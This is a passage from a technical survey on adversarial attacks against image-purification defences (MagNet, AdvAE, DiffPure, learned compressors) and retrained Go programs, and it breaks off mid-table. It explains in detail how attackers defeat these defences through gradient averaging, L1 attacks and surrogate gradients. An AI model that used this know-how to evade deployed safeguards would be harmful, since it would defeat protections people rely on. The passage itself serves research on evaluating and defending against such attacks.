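$$\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\sum_j f\big(R_j(x')\big)+d\sum_j\max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big).$$

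Here $f$ is the CW attack's loss for the target class, and the first sum adds this loss over all the reformers. The second sum is positive whenever a detector would reject the image, so the attack can include the detectors that Meng had to remove. A binary search sets $c$ and $d$ together.

Two safety margins helped the examples transfer to autoencoders the attacker had never seen. The attacker's detectors rejected 1% of clean images, ten times the defender's rate, so an image that passed them would probably pass the defender's too. Setting $\kappa=1$ also required the target class to outscore every other class by a small amount.

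| Dataset | Success against MagNet | Mean L2 distortion, no defence | Mean L2 distortion, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

These results cover the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, with a random wrong class as the target. MagNet forced the attacker to increase the distortion by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 distortion of 0.45 is still only about a quarter of the L2 size of a perturbation that moves every value in an image by 8/255. Carlini and Wagner had not tuned the number of autoencoders or the safety margins, and expected that tuning them would lower the distortion.

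The result seems to conflict with the 90% accuracy that Meng measured on mismatched autoencoders. The likely explanation is that a CW example with $\kappa=0$ lies just past the decision boundary of the one system it was computed on, so a slightly different reconstruction can move it back across. An attacker who allows a little more distortion gets an image that stays misclassified even when the reconstruction differs slightly.

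Retraining the autoencoder with the same method and data would probably not stop the old adversarial examples either. It would produce another autoencoder of the same kind, and the attack succeeded against the defender's 16 autoencoders even though the attacker had not used them to craft it.

### Averaging over random draws

Some defences draw from far more than 16 possibilities. A variational autoencoder can draw a new code on every pass, and diffusion purifiers add fresh noise. An attacker who computes the gradient for one draw may take a step that is useless for the next.

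The standard answer is expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker maximises the average loss over the random purifiers $t$ that the defence might apply, instead of the loss for one of them. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample is enough to estimate it:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_{t}\big[L(F(t(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb E_{t}\big[\nabla_x L(F(t(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(F(t_i(x)),y\big).$$

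At each step the attacker runs the defended system $k$ times with new random draws, averages the $k$ gradients and moves the image in the direction of the average. The noise in this estimate shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$. The attacker needs to know how the defence makes its random choices but not which choice it will make. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as a white box that has partly become a black box.

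An attack can defeat a random defence by averaging gradients over ten random draws at each step. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes such an attack on stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units inside a classifier. The defence's designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. The new attack took many steps, averaged ten gradients at each, and fixed a numerical fault in the gradients. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) also used ten draws to attack a network that labels every pixel of a randomly transformed image. Against this attack, the transformations no longer made the network more robust.

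An attack on a random defence has to make new random draws at every step. Another defence tested in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* enlarges each ImageNet photograph to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a frame of 331 pixels, which allows about 12,500 arrangements. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy against an attack on a small, fixed set of arrangements, and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". Accuracy stayed that high because the attack had overfitted to the fixed set. With new arrangements drawn at every step, accuracy fell to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of ten trials.

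Randomness can still give some real protection, as the two-dimensional example shows. The clean point is (1, 0), the attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.3, and the defended system's score is $x_1+b\,x_2$. Suppose the owner picks $b$ at random from two values.

| Possible values of $b$ | Attack computed for $b=3$ | Scores under the two values | Share of draws fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | (0.7, −0.3) | −0.2 and −1.1 | All |
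| 3 and −3 | (0.7, −0.3) | −0.2 and 1.6 | Half |

In the first row, both autoencoders have the same weakness, so choosing between them doesn't help. In the second row, their weaknesses are opposite. The two scores always add up to $2x_1$, which is at least 1.4, so no permitted point can make both scores negative, and the attacker's success rate can't exceed one half.

Averaging the two autoencoders' outputs would work even better than choosing between them at random. The average is $(x_1, 0)$, the perfect projection, and its score never falls below 0.7. The benefit here comes from the autoencoders being different, and choosing one at random gives only part of that benefit.

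### Retraining in rounds

Retraining differs from a random draw because the owner can teach the autoencoder about the attacks that beat the last version. Nguyen and Sinha (2017), in *A Learning Approach to Secure Learning*, used autoencoders on both sides of this contest. Their attack autoencoder $A$ receives a clean image and outputs an adversarial one. It minimises

$$\alpha\,\lVert x-A(x)\rVert_2-H\big(y,F(A(x))\big),$$

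where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the correct label and the classifier's prediction. The first term keeps the output close to the original image, and the second rewards a wrong prediction. The purifier $D$ has the opposite task. It receives an adversarial image $x'$ and minimises $\lVert x-D(x')\rVert_2+H(y,F(D(x')))$, so it has to restore both the image and its label.

The attack autoencoder reduced the accuracy of a frozen classifier with no purifier from 99.45% to 12.72% on MNIST and from 81.59% to 12.57% on CIFAR-10. It tended to push every image towards the same class, so images that already belonged to that class were still classified correctly. A version that aimed at each wrong class in turn reduced MNIST accuracy to zero. The CIFAR-10 attack was crude, with an average L2 distortion 60 times that of the CW attack.

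Nguyen and Sinha then trained a purifier on adversarial examples from one attack at a time. They tested it on the old examples, computed on the classifier alone, and on new ones computed on the purifier and classifier together. The table gives accuracy on MNIST.

| Attack used in training and testing | Clean images | Old examples | New examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.11% | 80.80% | 18.38% |
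| Attack autoencoder | 89.96% | 82.60% | 81.20% |
| CW | 88.98% | 72.27% | 91.00% |

In the FGSM row, accuracy again collapses once the attacker responds to the purifier. The defence appears to do much better in the other two rows, but the CW result can't be a valid measure of robustness. The system was more accurate on newly attacked images than on clean ones, and CW, which normally succeeds on every image, did far worse than a one-step attack. The CW run almost certainly failed for technical reasons. The attack autoencoder's weak result may have a similar cause, since that attack also depends on successful training through the purifier.

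In each round of a final experiment, Nguyen and Sinha attacked the current system with FGSM, added the new examples to all the earlier ones and retrained the purifier.

| Round | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a new FGSM attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no purifier) | 99.45% | 8.18% |
| 1 | 83.11% | 18.38% |
| 2 | 93.28% | 21.41% |
| 3 | 90.60% | 33.26% |
| 4 | 87.36% | 59.99% |
| 5 | 91.54% | 64.95% |

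Here the defence does improve by changing, even against an attacker who responds to each change, but it improves slowly. AdvAE, which recomputes the attack at every training step instead of once per round, reached 94.8% accuracy on MNIST at the same budget of 0.3 against PGD, a much stronger attack.

The researchers also proved that each round shrinks the set of inputs the system misclassifies, provided the purifier never spoils an image that the classifier would have labelled correctly and never loses its ability to clean an earlier example. The table contradicts the first condition, since clean accuracy fell by 16 points in the first round and never fully recovered.

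### Training attacker and defender together

The two networks can also train at the same time. In CycleAdvGAN (Jiang, Qiao and colleagues, 2019, *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN*), one network, $G_A$, turns clean images into adversarial ones, and another, $G_D$, turns adversarial images back into clean ones. Two more networks check whether the outputs look like real adversarial or real clean images. The adversarial training examples come from FGSM or its iterated version, BIM, and the classifier is already trained.

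The next table gives results for one MNIST classifier and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracies of 98.85% and 85%.

| Classifier and training attack | Original attack | Attack by $G_A$ | After cleaning by $G_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 6.12% | 2.54% | 98.12% |
| MNIST, BIM | 0.76% | 0.60% | 94.60% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 10.27% | 5.20% | 54.80% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 8.96% | 1.98% | 44.80% |

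$G_A$ does well against the bare classifier, and $G_D$ against the classifier's old attackers. It is unknown what happens when $G_A$ attacks a classifier protected by $G_D$, because Jiang and colleagues printed only asterisks in those cells of their transfer tables.

The training objective gives a reason to doubt that this was ever a real contest. It includes a "cycle" term,

$$\mathbb E_x\big[\lVert G_D(G_A(x))-x\rVert_1\big],$$

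which is small when the purifier can undo the attack. Both networks train to minimise it. The attack network therefore gets a reward for perturbations that its opponent can remove, whereas the attacker in AdvAE looks for perturbations that survive purification.

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, set up a true contest, though with a classifier in place of an autoencoder as the defender. An attack network $g$ and a classifier $f$ solve

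$$\max_g\ \min_f\ \mathbb E_{(x,y),\,z}\big[L\big(f(g(x,y,z)),y\big)\big],$$

where $z$ is a random choice that lets $g$ attack the same image in different ways and the budget limits every change. The classifier keeps learning from the attacked images while the attack network keeps adapting to the classifier.

Their aim was a better attack. An attack network that has trained against a moving classifier can't rely on the quirks of one set of parameters, so it should also fool classifiers it has never met. They measured success on frozen classifiers that had played no part in the training:

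- When the attacker knew the architecture but not the exact training data, the attack succeeded on 89.5% of MNIST images and 87.0% of CIFAR-10 images.
- When the attacker trained against a ResNet-18, the error rate on four other CIFAR-10 architectures was between 80% and 94%.
- On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, the error rate rose only from 12.9% on clean images to 21.6%.

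The main experiments give no success rate for this attack on the classifier that was still learning, but the frozen classifiers can be compared. An ordinary one fails badly against it, while one that had adversarial training before it was frozen mostly withstands the attack, even though it no longer changes.

Bose and colleagues' theory helps to explain this. They proved that, under certain conditions, swapping the maximum and minimum in the formula doesn't change the result. With the minimum outside, the classifier commits first and the attacker responds, and swapping them reverses that order. When the order makes no difference, the best possible fixed classifier does as well as one that can adapt to each attack. The conditions include a convex set of classifiers and an attack network that can compute any permitted change, which real networks satisfy only roughly. A real classifier also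 starts far from the ideal one, so it can still gain a lot from retraining.

### Defended agents in the game of Go

None of the image studies follows a strong defence and a strong attacker through several rounds of retraining and measures both at each stage. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) does this for the board game Go, using KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo 97% of the time. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it, a danger that human players can easily see.

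KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. The resulting version, from December 2023, won every game against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then continued training the adversary against successively newer versions of KataGo over several months. The adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 91% with only a slight variation on its old strategy, and the extra training used 19% as much computation as the defence.

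That win rate applies when KataGo examines 512 positions before each move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. At 4,096 positions, the retrained adversary won 65% of games, compared with 97% for the original adversary against the undefended program, so the defence gave some protection.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of retraining. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the updated KataGo. KataGo usually learned to beat the adversary it had just trained against and kept beating the earlier ones. However, a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. Training this adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program.

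This second adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, but the ninth adversary from the main series still won 42% when KataGo examined 65,536. Retraining had made KataGo harder to beat, mostly when it had time to search, but had not removed the weakness. Each new adversary used a ring with a different arrangement of stones inside it, and training against one arrangement did not help KataGo much against the next.

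Go has no perturbation budget, and the attacker plays a whole game instead of altering one image, so the win rates do not indicate how often an image attack would succeed. The amount of computation each side used is more relevant. In Go, the attacker caught up using between a twentieth and a fifth of the defender's computation.

For autoencoders the imbalance could be larger. Training AdvAE on CIFAR-10 takes 30 to 50 passes through about 50,000 images. Each image needs ten attack steps and one update per pass, which brings the total to about 16 to 28 million gradient calculations. A white-box attacker who spends 200 steps on an image could attack about 80,000 to 140,000 images with the same number of calculations. Retraining would be worthwhile only if it kept the attacker from getting the new parameters.

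### A model that never stops changing

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argued that defences will nevertheless have to change continually after deployment, because an attacker who finds a single mistake in a fixed model can submit the same input for ever. Robust accuracy does not measure this kind of attack.

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of $r$ on ordinary images. An attacker who submits ordinary images one by one needs $1/r$ attempts on average to find a mistake, and then repeats it. Over $m$ submissions the error rate is about

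$$\tilde r=\frac{m-1/r}{m}.$$

If a CIFAR-10 classifier has a 2% error rate and the attacker can make 10,000 submissions, the attacker needs about 50 attempts to find a mistake and then succeeds every time, for an overall error rate of 99.5%. The attacker doesn't need to perturb any images. To keep the overall rate to 5%, the classifier would need an error rate of about one in 10,000, which may be impossible on many tasks. Adversarial training usually makes this worse because it lowers clean accuracy. AdvAE's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 63.5%, so the attacker would find a mistake in fewer than three attempts.

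A random defence is still vulnerable if its probabilities stay fixed. Goodfellow called any fixed model, random or not, a "sitting duck". If the correct label is not the most likely output for some image, the system misclassifies that image at least half the time, and an attacker can keep submitting it. MagNet chooses among its autoencoders at random, so an image that fools five of eight fools the system on 62.5% of attempts.

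Goodfellow proposed a minimal example of a changing defence, a classifier that stores every input and does not classify any input it has seen before. The attacker then has to find a new mistake each time, and the error rate never rises above $r$, a limit that no fixed model with the same error rate can keep to.

Goodfellow offered this as a demonstration and listed its faults. An attacker can add a little noise to each copy, which forces the defender to reject near-duplicates too. Honest users also submit duplicates, as when two people check the same email for spam. A white-box attacker can collect thousands of different mistakes offline and submit each one once, for an error rate of 100%. Goodfellow hoped for a model that updates so unpredictably that an attacker who once knew everything about it soon no longer knows its current state, but did not say how to build one.

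A more basic objection is that continued training can go wrong. Goodfellow acknowledged that engineers freeze a model after testing it because they cannot yet guarantee that further updates will be safe. An attacker can also corrupt a model that learns from its users' inputs. A changing model's decision boundaries can't move far without causing mistakes on ordinary images, which limits how unpredictable the model can become. Goodfellow expected a changing model to work only in combination with other measures, such as refusing uncertain inputs and limiting the number of queries.

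In the master's thesis *Dynamic Defenses and the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Thomas (2019) ran a small test of the idea on MNIST. The attacker queried a classifier, trained a substitute on its outputs and computed adversarial examples on the substitute. Thomas compared a frozen classifier with one that kept learning from the images it received. With 4,000 initial training images, accuracy on the adversarial examples was 65.6% for the frozen classifier and 65.4% for the learning one. With 40,000, it was 83.9% and 83.8%.

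The learning also left accuracy on unaltered digits identical to three decimal places in every set-up. The classifier had hardly changed, so Thomas had in effect tested the same fixed target twice.

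## Attack types the defence has not seen

The adversaries that beat each new version of KataGo all used variations on one trick. An attacker can also switch to a kind of attack that the defender never prepared for. Four changes are possible, and a defence may withstand one and fail another:

- a new algorithm, such as AutoAttack in place of PGD, with the norm and budget unchanged
- a new norm, such as L2 in place of L-infinity
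- a new budget
- a new dataset, which changes the images and leaves the attack as it was

Many experiments change two of these at once, usually the algorithm and the norm.

### What robustness under one norm guarantees

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows every perturbation with an L2 size of up to 8/255, or 0.031. It excludes some larger ones, such as those that change only a single colour value. A proof that a CIFAR-10 system is safe at 8/255 under L-infinity would therefore guarantee its safety under L2 only up to 0.031. Common L2 budgets for these images are 0.5 and 1.0, which are 16 and 32 times as large. Even against an undefended network, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a mean L2 distortion of 0.17 for the easiest target class.

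Training against one norm may also give the defender no reason to prefer the system that resists another. In the two-dimensional example, the autoencoder returns $(x_1+b\,x_2,\ 0)$ and the defended system's score is $x_1+b\,x_2$. An attacker with budget $r$ can lower that score by

$$r\max(1,|b|)\ \text{under L1},\qquad r\sqrt{1+b^2}\ \text{under L2},\qquad r(1+|b|)\ \text{under L-infinity}.$$

For the clean point (1, 0) and a budget of 0.6, the lowest scores the attacker can reach are:

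| Norm | $b=0$ | $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| L2 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| L-infinity | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Training against L1 attacks cannot tell these two autoencoders apart, but an L-infinity attack defeats the second one.

### L1 attacks on MagNet

MagNet's autoencoders train on clean images only, so that they might stop attacks not yet invented. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tested that hope with the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds an L1 term to the CW attack:

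$$\min_\delta\ c\cdot f(x+\delta)+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1.$$

With $\beta=0$, EAD is the same as the CW attack. With a larger $\beta$, each step of EAD resets every value that has moved by $\beta$ or less to its original and pulls the others back by $\beta$, which concentrates the perturbation on the pixels that most affect the classifier's output.

They generated untargeted adversarial examples against the undefended classifier from 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset, then tested them on MagNet. The attacker knew nothing about the defence. The table shows each attack's best success rate and the mean L2 distortion of the successful examples.

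| Attack | MNIST, success | MNIST, L2 | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 10% | 1.48 | 52% | 0.13 |
| EAD | 90.2% | 2.80 | 79.8% | 0.81 |

The EAD perturbations were about twice as large as CW's in L2 on MNIST and six times as large on CIFAR-10. Size alone does not explain the MNIST result, because Lu and colleagues also ran CW at higher confidence settings, which produce larger perturbations, and never got more than 10% of its examples past MagNet.

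The training noise may be part of the reason. MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder learned to remove Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.025, which almost never changes any one value by more than 0.1, so its training included hardly any large changes to a few pixels. Meng's results fit this explanation, since among the CW attacks MagNet scored lowest against the L0 version, which also changes few pixels.

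Attempts to strengthen MagNet had mixed effects. Adding two prediction detectors reduced EAD's best success rate on MNIST to 55.6%. Widening the autoencoder's layers from 3 filters to 256 would have looked like an improvement in tests that used only CW, because it made MagNet better against that attack. But it made MagNet worse against EAD, which then succeeded on 94.3% of MNIST images and 93.7% of CIFAR-10 images.

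Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce Meng's results. Their copy let through 52% of CW examples on CIFAR-10, whereas Meng's handled more than 80% of them correctly at every confidence level, so the original might also have done better against EAD. Still, the jump from 10% to 90% on MNIST came from changing the attack while keeping the same copy of MagNet. Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack on MagNet had relied on knowing that the defence used autoencoders, but EAD succeeded in the oblivious setting, where MagNet had looked strongest.

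### AdvAE against an attack with no size limit

AdvAE trained on L-infinity PGD examples. Li and colleagues also attacked the whole defended system with CW, which minimises L2 distortion.

| Defence | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, CW | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAE | 94.8% | 82.7% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training of the classifier | 97.2% | 93.0% | 48.2% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues concluded that L-infinity training gives substantial protection against L2 attacks on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. The scores do not support this, because the two attacks have different success criteria. PGD must stay within a perturbation budget, and an image counts as safe if the attack fails. For CW, they state no limit on perturbation size and do not report how large the perturbations were.

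Suppose the nearest adversarial examples to four images lie at L2 distances of 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 and 3.0. A perfect attack limited to a distance of 0.5 leaves 75% accuracy, one limited to 1.0 leaves 50%, and one with no limit leaves 0%. The CW attack has no limit, so a competent version should produce a result like the 0.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against any system, including one that forces the attacker to use ten times the usual distortion.

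The MNIST scores are not reliable evidence of L2 robustness, because an attack with no limit on distortion that fails on 82.7% or 93.0% of images must have stopped searching too early or followed poor gradients. To compare the defences, Li and colleagues would have needed to report the mean distortion or the accuracy at a stated L2 budget.

Vaishnavi and colleagues limited the L2 distortion to 3 in their end-to-end CW attack on AAA. The next table gives accuracy on the native classifiers.

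| Training | MNIST, CW | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of the classifier | 52.10% | 62.16% | 49.43% |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction loss | 65.86% | 21.87% | 55.67% |
| Autoencoder, both losses | 74.44% | 63.98% | 69.35% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the autoencoder with reconstruction loss alone does far worse than adversarial training against PGD, the attack used to train both, but better against CW. The ranking of two defences can therefore reverse when the norm changes. However, the CW scores may be too high, because the attack used $c=100$, which gives little weight to keeping the perturbation small, and so may have missed adversarial examples within the limit.

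### Adversarial training and purification under an unseen norm

Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, compared several defences under two norms with fixed budgets. Their own purifier has no trained parameters. It represents each image as a tensor network, a product of many small arrays of numbers, which it fits to the image at run time. It starts with a smaller copy of the image, made by averaging neighbouring pixels, which makes the perturbation look more like Gaussian noise. It then raises the resolution step by step, penalising departures from the coarser version to keep the perturbation from returning.

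The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-50 under AutoAttack, with budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 1.0 for L2.

| Defence | Clean | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% |
| AToP | 89.1% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| Tensor-network purifier | 88.3% | 73.2% | 67.0% |

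Models adversarially trained against the wrong norm score 28.6 points lower under L2 attacks and 9.5 points lower under L-infinity attacks than models trained against the matching norm. Both attacks limit the size of the perturbation, so this is much better evidence of a failure to generalise than the CW scores for AdvAE. Two forms of adversarial training meant to cover many attack types scored more evenly across the norms, but neither scored above 40% on either one.

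The purifiers' scores are less trustworthy. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) computed exact gradients through the purifier and reduced DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 from a published 71.29% to 45.83%. That would put it slightly below the classifier trained for L-infinity. Under L2, however, the purifiers keep their advantage against a stronger attack. Dou and colleagues used exact gradients and the same L2 budget of 1.0, and measured 60.8% for DiffPure and 53.5% for a masked autoencoder without classification fine-tuning, both far above the L-infinity classifier's 19.2%. The studies used different classifiers, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

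No such correction exists for the tensor-network purifier. Lin and colleagues argue that it is harder to attack because it has no fixed parameters, but an attacker can run the same published algorithm. They tested it against AutoAttack and PGD with averaged gradients, and describe no attack designed for it. BPDA would be an obvious one to try. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that the robustness of defences has often been overstated when they lacked strong, tailored tests.

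The purifier's score also varies widely with the classifier. Under the same L-infinity attack, it scored 73.2% with the ResNet-50 but only 55.27% with an ordinary 28-layer Wide ResNet. The purifier takes about 12 seconds to process a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.5 seconds for a diffusion purifier.

Papers sometimes test a defence less thoroughly under unseen norms than under the familiar one. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 66.23% for its purifier across L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks, but it uses its deterministic white-box attack only under L-infinity.

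### New algorithms and new budgets

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, tested how well a detector detects attacks from algorithms it was not trained on. The detector uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, rather than an autoencoder. A small number of added parameters learn to separate clean photographs of faces from attacked ones. The researchers trained the detector on one attack at a time and tested it on that attack and seven others.

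Accuracy was at least 98% in 49 of the 56 pairings of a training attack with a different test attack. Five of the seven exceptions were tests on TIPIM, an attack that hides a person's identity in a photograph. The detector trained on FGSM had 94.47% accuracy on TIPIM but a macro-F1 score of 84.39%. Macro-F1 gives the clean and attacked classes equal weight, so the difference means that one class was much rarer in the test and the detector did worse on it.

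These results show transfer among similar attacks, since most of the eight are variants of FGSM. No attack was designed to evade the detector. The data are also flawed because the clean photographs came from CelebA and the attacked ones from CelebA-HQ, a separate high-quality version. The detector could have learned to recognise the collection instead of the attack. It cannot have relied on that alone, or TIPIM would have been as easy to detect as the others. A test on unaltered CelebA-HQ photographs would show how many it wrongly flags.

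The tests used perturbation budgets of 5/255 and 10/255. The detector trained on FGSM and tested on TIPIM had a macro-F1 of 84.39% in one set of results and 98.76% in the other. The lower score is probably for the smaller budget, because smaller perturbations are harder to detect. MagNet's detectors also caught more adversarial images when an attack had a larger budget.

For a system without detectors, a larger budget can only help the attacker, because it allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The main experiments tested AdvAE and AAA against PGD at their training budgets, so they don't show how quickly accuracy falls at larger budgets.

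Adversarial training has the advantage over purification when only the attack algorithm changes. Lin and colleagues found that adversarially trained classifiers had more similar accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD with averaged gradients, both at 8/255, than purifiers did. The likely reason is that both attacks can get usable gradients from a classifier without a purifier, while a random purifier with many steps can block one attack's search but not the other's.

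### From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100

Lin and colleagues also applied DiffPure to CIFAR-100 using a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, which has different classes. The protected classifier was a Wide ResNet trained on the dataset in use.

| Dataset | Clean, no defence | Clean, DiffPure | AutoAttack, DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.86% | 38.09% | 33.79% |

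Robust accuracy halved because the purifier damages unaltered images, not because the attack became more effective. Judging by the clean and robust accuracies, the attack succeeded on about 21% of correctly classified images on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on CIFAR-100. Lin and colleagues attribute the damage to the diffusion model, which redraws every picture as something from the ten classes it was trained on. Poor accuracy on clean images was also the main problem when owners replaced the classifier behind an autoencoder.

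In the same comparison, an adversarially trained classifier had 39.18% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. That classifier had trained on CIFAR-100, so its result shows what retraining achieves and can't show whether adversarial training carries over to new data. The tensor-network purifier reached 44.53% when used with the same classifier, so the purifier added only about five points.

A purifier can handle images unlike those it was trained on. Chen and Lu's masked autoencoder, trained on CIFAR-10, lowered an ImageNet classifier's clean accuracy by only three points. It learned to restore the picture it receives, whereas DiffPure adds noise to the whole picture and relies on its diffusion model to fill in the lost detail.

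### Naturally corrupted images

Images can also be damaged without an attacker. CIFAR-10-C is a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. Vaishnavi and colleagues used it to compare AAA with adversarial training on three classifiers. The two defences did about equally well with the ResNet, but AAA was more accurate on corrupted images with VGG-19 and the four-layer network.

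Part of that advantage may come from AAA's higher accuracy on clean images, which was 6 points above that of adversarial training with VGG-19 and 10 points above with the four-layer network. The comparison measured each defence against the original, undefended classifier, so any loss of clean accuracy counted against a defence.

Vaishnavi and colleagues ran this test to check for masked gradients. Blurring a photograph doesn't require gradients, so a defence cannot score well on this test by making its gradients useless. They cite earlier research showing that adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy images, while defences that relied on vanishing gradients did not. AAA's result is therefore some reassurance that masked gradients did not inflate its white-box scores.

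A defence that scores well on corrupted images may still fail against an attack, because the corruptions are not chosen to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the effects of random pixel changes on the output mostly cancel out, but an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up. If all the weights have the same magnitude, an attacker's changes to a CIFAR-10 image typically affect the output about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55, times as much as random changes of the same size.

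Adversarial training can improve robustness to adversarial examples while reducing robustness to common image corruptions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) compares classifiers on CIFAR-10-C by mean corruption error, where an ordinary classifier scores 100 and lower is better. Adversarial training scored 108, slightly worse than no defence. AutoAugment, a set of image transformations tuned to improve clean accuracy, scored 64.

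### Does clean-data training generalise better?

Several recent papers argue that adversarial training protects poorly against attack types not used in training, and that purification generalises better. Some, but not all, of the tests behind this claim used an attacker who took the defence into account.

| Defence and study | What was new | Did the attack account for the defence? |
|---|---|---|
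| MagNet, Lu and colleagues | Algorithm and norm | No |
| AdvAE, Li and colleagues | Algorithm and norm | Yes, but with no stated size limit |
| AAA, Vaishnavi and colleagues | Algorithm and norm | Yes |
| CLIP detector, Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Algorithm and budget | No |
| Tensor-network purifier, Lin and colleagues | Norm and dataset | Standard attacks, none designed for it |
| DiffPure and masked autoencoder, Dou and colleagues | Norm | Yes, with exact gradients |

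The best evidence for the claim is the exact-gradient test under L2, where the two purifiers not trained on attacks scored 53.5% and 60.8%. The advantage disappears under the norm used in adversarial training. Dou and colleagues list three adversarially trained Wide ResNets with 60.73% to 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 40.65% for their masked autoencoder in front of a classifier of the same architecture. The adversarially trained networks had a million extra training images, which accounts for some of the gap.

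The defences in these comparisons also differ in two ways: the purifier is a separate model of what images look like and learns from clean images, while adversarial training trains the classifier itself on attacks. Purifiers trained on attacks help to separate the effects of these differences. ADBM fine-tunes a diffusion model on images with adversarial noise. In Dou and colleagues' tests, it scored 47.7% under L-infinity and 63.3% under L2, compared with 42.2% and 60.8% for DiffPure with the same classifier architecture. *DBLP* (2025) describes a purifier trained only on L-infinity attacks that still did much better than adversarial training under L1 and L2.

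A purifier trained on attacks can therefore still generalise to a new norm. Training on clean images is not enough either, since MagNet was trained that way and failed against an L1 attack by an attacker unaware of the defence. The advantage more likely comes from a strong model of natural images, which MagNet's small autoencoders lacked. A direct test would be to train one autoencoder on clean images and an identical one on PGD examples, then attack both end to end under several norms with stated budgets.

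## Compression and diffusion models as stronger purifiers

MagNet's autoencoders were too small to learn much about what photographs look like. Researchers have since tried much larger learned image compressors and diffusion models as purifiers. Both can produce sharp, natural-looking images, which should be easier to classify than blurred ones. But they also require far more computation per image, which can make the gradient through the purifier unreliable or impractical to compute. A high score under attack may therefore be due to the difficulty of carrying out the attack rather than better purification.

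### Compression with a rounded code

A learned compressor is an autoencoder that quantises its code, which means it rounds each entry to one of a limited set of values. The decoder rebuilds the image from the rounded entries. If an entry is 3.2 for a clean image and 3.4 for its altered version, both round to 3, and that part of the perturbation disappears. If the entries are 3.4 and 3.6, they round to 3 and 4, and the difference grows from 0.2 to 1. An adaptive attacker therefore looks for perturbations that rounding enlarges.

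Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{rate}}+\lambda\,\mathcal D-\beta\,\mathcal R,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{rate}}$ is the estimated number of bits, $\mathcal D$ is the distortion (the average distance between an image and its reconstruction) and $\mathcal R$ is the realism. Realism measures how closely the reconstructions, taken as a group, resemble real photographs. A model trained only for low distortion blurs fine texture such as leaves, while one trained for realism invents a plausible substitute.

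*Keep It Real* tests six compressors in front of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Hyperprior, ELIC and JPEG are designed for low distortion, and HiFiC is designed for realism. The other two, MRIC and CRDR, have an adjustable realism setting. The table gives accuracy under 10-step PGD at 4/255 for four of the six, with CRDR at two realism settings. In the last column, the attacker takes gradients from a U-Net trained to imitate the compressor.

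| Compressor | Clean | Attack on classifier alone | Compressor's own gradient | Identity gradient (BPDA) | Imitation's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
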